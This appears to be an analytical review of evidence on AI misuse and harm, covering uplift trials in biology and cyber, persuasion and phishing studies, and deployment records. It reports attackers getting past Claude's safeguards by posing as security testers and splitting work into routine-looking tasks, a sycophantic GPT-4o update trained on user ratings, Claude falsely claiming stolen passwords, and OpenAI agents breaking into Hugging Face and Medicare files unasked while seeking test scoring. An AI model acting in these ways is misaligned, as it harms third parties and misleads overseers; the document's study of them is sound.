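*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so completing them produced nothing dangerous.

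The endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. They got safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could read websites and watch videos, but software blocked every AI tool. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

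Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. That difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To use more of the data, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

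| Estimate | Success with models divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and last intervals come from different calculations and end at the same number by coincidence. According to the last row, the models probably made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data also fit anything from a quarter less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely.

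### A reassuring and a worrying interpretation

One reason for reassurance is that only 4 of the 77 people in the group with models succeeded. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the success rate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 27% for the group with models. The virologists' median was 40%. Given the 4 successes, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, so the typical forecast was much too high.

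The participants' work was also easier than an attacker's would be. They didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some of the tasks were simplified. The developers' filters didn't block their use of the models.

The upper end of the interval could be cause for concern. If 5 in 100 novices would succeed at something without a model, 2.62 times as many is 13 in 100. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These comparisons aren't independent, since someone who gets through an early step is more likely to reach the later ones, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. But they do suggest that the models helped people get started, and some who ran out of time might have finished with a few more weeks.

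Novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, although models can sometimes identify a problem from one. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors argues that people may be slow to learn how to use models well, and that others may later build tools that make the same models more useful. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

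The trial gives fairly strong evidence that few novices could do this work with a mid-2025 model. How much the model helped them is less clear, because the evidence is weak, though it best fits a modest benefit. The trial does not prove that there was no uplift, and it gives little support for a large effect.

### Biology on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains when novices answered questions or wrote code instead of handling samples. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The odds ratio for growing cells in the laboratory trial was about 1.8.

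Novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert results. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Bean and colleagues found the same gap when members of the public asked models for medical advice.

The study is less tidy than the laboratory trial because ten of its 57 participants did most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. In the study's most quoted result on safeguards, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is a weaker finding than if 89.6% had said it was easy.

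One set, a long virology problem, showed no gain from using models. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the result is only suggestive.

Developers' own trials also mostly test written work. Anthropic has run several in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a model, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial on writing virology protocols. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on that card, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus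 4.6, so a higher score doesn't mean that the plan would work.

Written tasks probably show more uplift than laboratory work because the model can produce the whole answer. A novice can get full marks by copying a correct paragraph without understanding it, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows the movements. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot. In the DNA task, people with models sent in their first orders sooner, but the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, so these people got the right materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

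This is the bottleneck argument in practice, though it may not hold forever. A model that watched the user through a camera and corrected their technique could supply some of the missing skill.

### Persuading people against human experts

Persuading people by text requires no physical step, and models are already better at it than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something else.

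The elite human opponents had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | Further shift achieved by models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
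| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

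The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, participants were donating money they had just been given, and the canvassers may be less comfortable persuading people by text than on a doorstep.

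Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give. A campaign that needs people to hold an opinion until election day would have to keep talking to them. Fading would matter less to a fraudster, who needs only one payment.

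### Does persuasion depend on the truth?

The models seem to be more persuasive because they make more checkable claims. The number of such claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, for both humans and models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), similarly found that the factual richness of the answers mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring to the individual. Another team found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, so the effect of personalisation remains unsettled.

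In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought that partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A model can therefore be persuasive without being inaccurate, but a developer who trained one only to change minds would have no reason to expect it to stay accurate.

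Persuasion isn't misuse by itself. Using a conversation to raise money for a real charity is legitimate, but the same words would be fraud if the charity were fake. A campaigner who sends voters huge numbers of selective but true claims is harder to classify. That seems closer to ordinary politics on a new scale, whereas deliberately using false claims is misuse.

### Fraudulent messages

Most trials of phishing, in which a message tricks people into opening a link or giving away a password, date from 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), people clicked the link in 12% of control emails, 54% of those written by human experts, 54% of those a model wrote alone, and 56% of those a model wrote and a person could revise.

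*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails inside a large organisation and also found those written by humans and by models about equally effective. The topic mattered much more than the writer. Among the human-written emails, 18.9% of those that seemed to come from a supervisor got a click, against 0.9% of those on common phishing themes. Clicks overstate the damage, since only 25 of the 71 people who clicked on a human-written email entered any data.

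Matching experts is still a large gain for a fraudster who isn't one, and the model's emails cost far less to produce in bulk. Neither trial measured that gain directly, because neither compared the emails unskilled people write with a model to those they write alone. Both trials also tested single emails, while a fraud that runs over days of conversation is closer to the persuasion experiments. But a fraudster posing as a person can't send 294 words in under a second, so he would probably have to slow the model's replies, which would reduce its performance to the level of a coached debater. That's still far better than most fraudsters can manage, and he could run thousands of such conversations at once.

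There appears to be no published trial of this kind with 2026 models.

### Novices attempting cyberattacks

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) had people attempt one hacking exercise with only the internet and then a different one with a model as well. Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22% that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34). Practice could also explain the rise, because everyone used the model in the second exercise.

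*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The research institute RAND ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Most estimates of how much the models helped were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without a model.

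On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. If half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, the margin of error on the 18-point gain could be as wide as 22 points. Novices gained most on the opening questions, similar to how models had helped laboratory novices get started.

Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with models were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. The filters were off in the laboratory trial, so it comes closer to measuring the models' ability alone.

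RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the results of its trial were soon out of date. It compared agents available in April 2026 with human performance and concluded that they make attacks possible for many more people than the models of 2025 did, including people without special expertise. The study didn't compare people working with and without a model. But once an agent can complete an attack from a short instruction, the user's skill matters much less, and a trial would mainly measure whether a novice can get the agent to start.

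### What a trial with current models would need to show

The trials use different baselines. In biology and cybersecurity the baseline is a novice with internet access, while in persuasion and phishing it is a skilled human.

| Domain | Result with a model | Comparison | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, core sequence | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% with the internet | No |
| Biology on a screen | Over 17% correct | About 5% with the internet | Yes |
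| Easiest cyberattack, novices | 18 points higher | Novices without a model | Uncertain |
| Phishing emails | 54% clicked | 54% for human experts | No |
| Charity donations | 21.3 pence more than control | 6.6 pence more for canvassers | Yes |

Still, models fairly clearly help most with harmful tasks whose end product is text, and least with those that require hands-on work.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The forecasters expected little change if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and their median prediction was that 7% of the group with models would succeed. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

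A repeat of the same size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points from the 6.6% baseline. An equal chance of detecting a doubling would require nearly 300 people in each group. Researchers should say beforehand how large an effect would matter. A result of "no significant difference" would be reassuring only if its interval excluded that effect. The 2025 interval doesn't exclude a doubling.

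Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. METR estimates that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. The post proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with quicker tests of each model released in between. This works when the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards, but not when the model's weights are already public.

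Even a good trial of novices would leave out the people who may gain most. Anthropic believes Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and none of these trials tests that. To test it, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, agree on what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and keep the results from becoming a guide for attackers.

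## Records of harm and misuse from models in use

Records from models in use include rare, severe harms that trials can't capture. A court decision about a precedent that a model invented, or a company's notice that it has banned a fraudster, is evidence that a harm or an attempt at one occurred. The records sometimes show how often such cases happen, but they rarely show whether the model caused the outcome, because nobody knows what the person would have done without the model.

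### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health emergency or an unhealthy attachment while using ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

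The message figure in the second row also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the user percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would count them more than once.

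These figures describe the users' condition, not harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got useful help. The estimates are also very sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, if 500 people in a million are in crisis, a detector that finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimate would then be 0.14%, when the true figure is 0.05%.

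Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about the subject, it reports that compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Because these conversations were chosen to be difficult, multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of people harmed. Clinicians who judged a separate set of responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the subjects they reviewed, so any count of bad responses would depend on who judged them.

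OpenAI had already admitted to failures in real conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said that its filters had let some content through because they rated it as less serious than it was, and that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. By October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on long conversations chosen for their difficulty. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so a change in the weekly percentages alone wouldn't show whether users were better or worse off.

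### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering. Users posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from the company's usual tests and from a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated agreeable replies more highly.

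The episode is strong evidence that a harmful change can pass a developer's tests while pleasing users. It provides little evidence of how much harm the change caused, because OpenAI published no estimate of how many people made a worse decision during those days. A company could investigate this by releasing an update gradually, to randomly chosen users first, and comparing how often they and everyone else later show signs of crisis. That comparison would come closer to showing cause than a weekly percentage does.

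### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. In their *Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

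A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a dangerous reply, and the count means little without knowing how many times it should have recommended help. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say that ChatGPT caused the death, but people who have had such thoughts are also the ones a bad reply is most likely to harm.

The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 such suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists the Raines' suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge in April let another suit continue alongside a related state court case. Neither order decided whether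 ChatGPT had contributed to a death.

In a newer case, Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, feared that her medication was affecting her speech when she was about to start interviewing for jobs. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports her parents' allegation that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, around two days after her last dose. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

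OpenAI called her death heartbreaking. It said that the model was an older one that is no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are accurate, the link between advice and outcome is easier to trace here than in the Raine case. There is a written schedule, a medical reason why following it would be dangerous, and a neurologist who told the Times that he wouldn't have considered reducing the drug. The main uncertainty is whether she would have stopped taking the drug anyway. Nobody in this account intended harm, so the case would be a clear example of residual harm.

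The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. The states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings.

### Invented precedents in court

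Invented legal citations are unusually well documented, because anyone can check whether a case exists and judges put their findings in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged.

His total has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By the end of May 2026 there were 1,522. There were 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

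The total can rise even as models make fewer errors, because more people may use AI to write filings, fewer may check the citations, and judges and opposing lawyers may get better at spotting fakes. Heavier use can also outweigh a lower error rate in answers to disallowed requests.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, an increase of a fifth. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 207 American decisions involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. If summer associates are typical of lawyers, growth in the number of users can't explain a rise that large, so lawyers must also be using AI for more of their work or courts must be catching more of the errors.

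The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

The decline may partly reflect the time it takes to find decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But the database contained only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older ones later. By November, nearly eight months had passed since the end of the first quarter, but less than two since the end of the third, so he had had less time to find third-quarter decisions. Finding another 86 of them would eliminate the decline.

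Even if the decline is real, the database doesn't show what caused it. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so one can't check whether the errors come mainly from old models. Fear of penalties could also have made lawyers more careful.

Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), a separate Canadian count, reports 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to September 2026, and says that the rise isn't slowing. These are annual figures, and Charlotin's annual figure also rose in 2026. Both counts are compatible with a decline after a peak early that year.

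People without a lawyer account for 83% of the Canadian decisions and about 59% of Charlotin's American ones. In August, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said their filings had become better written but contained more fictitious references. This is an example of the overreliance problem, because polished writing gives readers less reason to doubt the citations, and someone without legal training may not know how to check them.

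Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented cases, but they are the easiest legal error to catch. When a model misdescribes a real case, a simple search will still find the case, so someone has to read it to notice the mistake. Charlotin's database includes many errors of this kind, and courts probably miss a larger share of them than of invented cases.

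### Security flaws in released software

Public software projects keep a history of every change, so researchers can sometimes trace a security flaw to the change that introduced it. It is hard to tell whether a model wrote that change.

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, by Fu and colleagues, examined 733 pieces of code that programmers on public projects had labelled as written by an AI tool. Security scanners and a manual review found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python code and 24.2% of the JavaScript code. Programmers who label their AI-written code may not be typical, and attackers may not be able to exploit every weakness that a scanner finds.

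Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, looks for publicly reported software flaws that AI coding tools introduced. For each flaw, the team finds the change that fixed it, works back to the change that introduced it, and checks for a signature that some coding agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The team linked 6 flaws published in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 published in February and 35 published in March. It thinks the true number is five to ten times higher, because many tools leave no signature and programmers can remove the signatures that others leave.

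The signature method has further limits. Agents that sign their work by default will look worse than those that don't. A signature shows only that an agent took part in the change, and a person may have written some of the lines. Flaws often stay hidden for months or years, so the figures for recent code are incomplete.

Agents were also writing far more code, so the monthly rise doesn't show that AI-written code is getting less secure. To compare models with people, researchers would need the share of all code changes that agents make. If agents write 5% of the changes and introduce 5% of the flaws, they are no worse than people. These records do show that flaws in model-written code are reaching released software, which benchmarks such as SusVibes can't show.

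### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

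Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from examining the targets' systems to sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in. They got round Claude's training by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Dividing the work this way exploits the same weakness as the experiment that paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 did.

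Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and the obstacle will shrink as models hallucinate less.

Ars Technica reported at the time that several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that other defenders normally use to check such a report and search their own networks for the same intruders. The attackers had relied mostly on freely available tools, and few of the intrusions succeeded. Some researchers also found it hard to believe that the attackers got so much more out of the model than ordinary users did.

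The percentage is difficult to interpret even if it's correct. If a model carries out 900 of an operation's 1,000 actions, it has done 90% of the work by that count, but the other 100 actions may include the decisions that required skill. The figure also doesn't measure uplift. A well-funded state group could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, more slowly or with more staff, and Anthropic had no way to observe that alternative.

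A year later, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network without human help. This weakens doubts about whether a model could do this kind of thing at all, but it doesn't confirm what Claude did in 2025, because the tests involved a much newer model.

### Fraud and propaganda

OpenAI's reports mostly describe more ordinary misuse. Ben Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. They saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", but did not see them gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. That finding may no longer hold, because it predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity.

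In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to romance scammers, fake law firms and people linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. They still needed false identities, social media accounts and a way to collect the money. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes that several of the accounts used the chatbot alongside other tools.

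In one case, a refusal achieved little because the people behind the request evidently had the staff and money to carry on without the model's help. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. But the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

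Reaching an audience is another obstacle that models haven't removed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts that promoted a fake research institute supposedly based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. This fits with the persuasion experiments. Models changed people's minds there, but the researchers had paid those people to have the conversations, whereas a propagandist first has to get an audience's attention.

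| Case | What the model contributed | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Most of the technical steps | Chose targets, made the main decisions, checked results |
| Romance and legal scams | More fluent, engaging messages | Set up identities and accounts, collected the money |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | Edited status reports; refused to plan the campaign | Planned and ran the operations |
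| Russian research institute | Social media posts | Built the website and hid their origins |

Google's threat intelligence team reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It reported that state-backed hackers and propagandists were using AI for research, writing and coding, but hadn't yet gained abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. All three companies' findings are consistent with models saving time for people who already had some skill. That can still increase total harm by letting those people do more.

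### Referrals to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter over possible violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the number is the company's own claim and that OpenAI gave no breakdown. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, how many users they came from, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

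OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to news reports on two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. After 54 days, a court released the man with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could use the messages to judge his intentions, but not whether ChatGPT had helped, discouraged or provoked him.

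The number of cases OpenAI refers to the police may rise because the company has changed its rules, even if users are no more violent than before. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a policy of notifying the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others. The company had revised its approach after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 over repeated questions about gun violence but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had changed its referral procedure.

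Relatives of victims in the Tumbler Ridge case have sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that the court shouldn't hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's credible threats.

HeadTopics also reports that the British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders saw a list of more than 30 attacks worldwide, with over 70 deaths, in which the attackers had allegedly used AI. Brian Fishman of OpenAI said it was unsurprising that ChatGPT appeared so often, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. This is a fair point when comparing products, because if three in five chatbot users use ChatGPT, we would expect it in about 18 of 30 such cases even if it were no more helpful than its rivals.

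The list is also weak evidence that AI made the attacks possible. A growing share of the population uses chatbots for everyday questions, so a growing share of attackers will have used one too, just as earlier attackers used search engines. To show that AI made an attack possible, investigators would have to work out what the attacker learned from the chatbot and whether the attacker could easily have found it elsewhere. For example, a model allegedly supplied a map of a school before a stabbing in Finland, but the attacker may well have been able to find one easily without it.

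OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates. It already publishes some counts regularly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover, whereas OpenAI mostly sets its own rules for reporting threats of violence, so counts of the two kinds of report are a poor guide to which problem is more common.

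### Harm that nobody requested

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In June, OpenAI's agents had also reached non-public files of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Nobody had asked for either intrusion, so any damage counts as residual harm. OpenAI later paused some of its training. Testers had already measured agents' disregard for limits in simulations, and the Hugging Face attack shows that it can affect real organisations. The attack also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

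### What providers miss and what they publish

A provider sees what people type into its product, but usually not what they do with the answer. OpenAI can tell that someone asked for a persuasive email about an investment, but a bank holds the record of the payment and the police hold the victim's complaint. If an attacker divides the work among several services, each provider sees only part of it. Providers also mostly ban careless users, so threat reports leave out people who hide their purpose well.

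The companies choose which cases to publish, and their incentives conflict. A report of a sophisticated attack advertises the model's ability and the company's vigilance, while a finding that attackers gained nothing new reassures customers and regulators. Some of the doubts about GTG-1002 came from suspicion about these incentives. This selection makes the number of published cases a poor measure of the amount of misuse, though it doesn't make the reports false.

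No provider can monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer. Better safeguards on commercial models could push more misuse onto these unmonitored models. Suppose 100 fraud rings use a commercial chatbot and 20 use open-weight models. If stricter monitoring drives half of the first group to open-weight models, the provider sees misuse fall by 50%, although there are still 120 rings. A fall in bans could therefore mean that safeguards work, that attackers have moved, or that they have learned to hide.

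Providers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing their records. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. If one company had detected 40 criminal networks, another 30, and 6 were on both lists, the same method would give an estimate of 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 networks. The method assumes that each network is equally likely to turn up on either list. Networks that use only one company's product would make the estimate too high, and skilled ones that evade both companies would make it too low. The estimate would leave out networks that use only open-weight models.

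## How deployers weigh the risks against the benefits

Developers must decide whether to release a model before any records of its use exist. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI described its decision as a balance between minimising risk, enabling positive uses and learning from release. It didn't say how much weight it gave each, so readers couldn't tell what test result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between developers, and they predicted that delaying it another six months would reduce that effect.

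Learning from release is the oddest of the three aims, because the lessons mostly benefit the developer and later users, while the first users bear the risk. OpenAI learned a good deal about sycophancy from the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, but anyone who had acted on the model's flattery before then bore the consequences.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have since tied their decisions to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches a High threshold. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The break-in at Hugging Face showed why the rule on development matters, since unreleased models did the damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends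 what safeguards a model needs.

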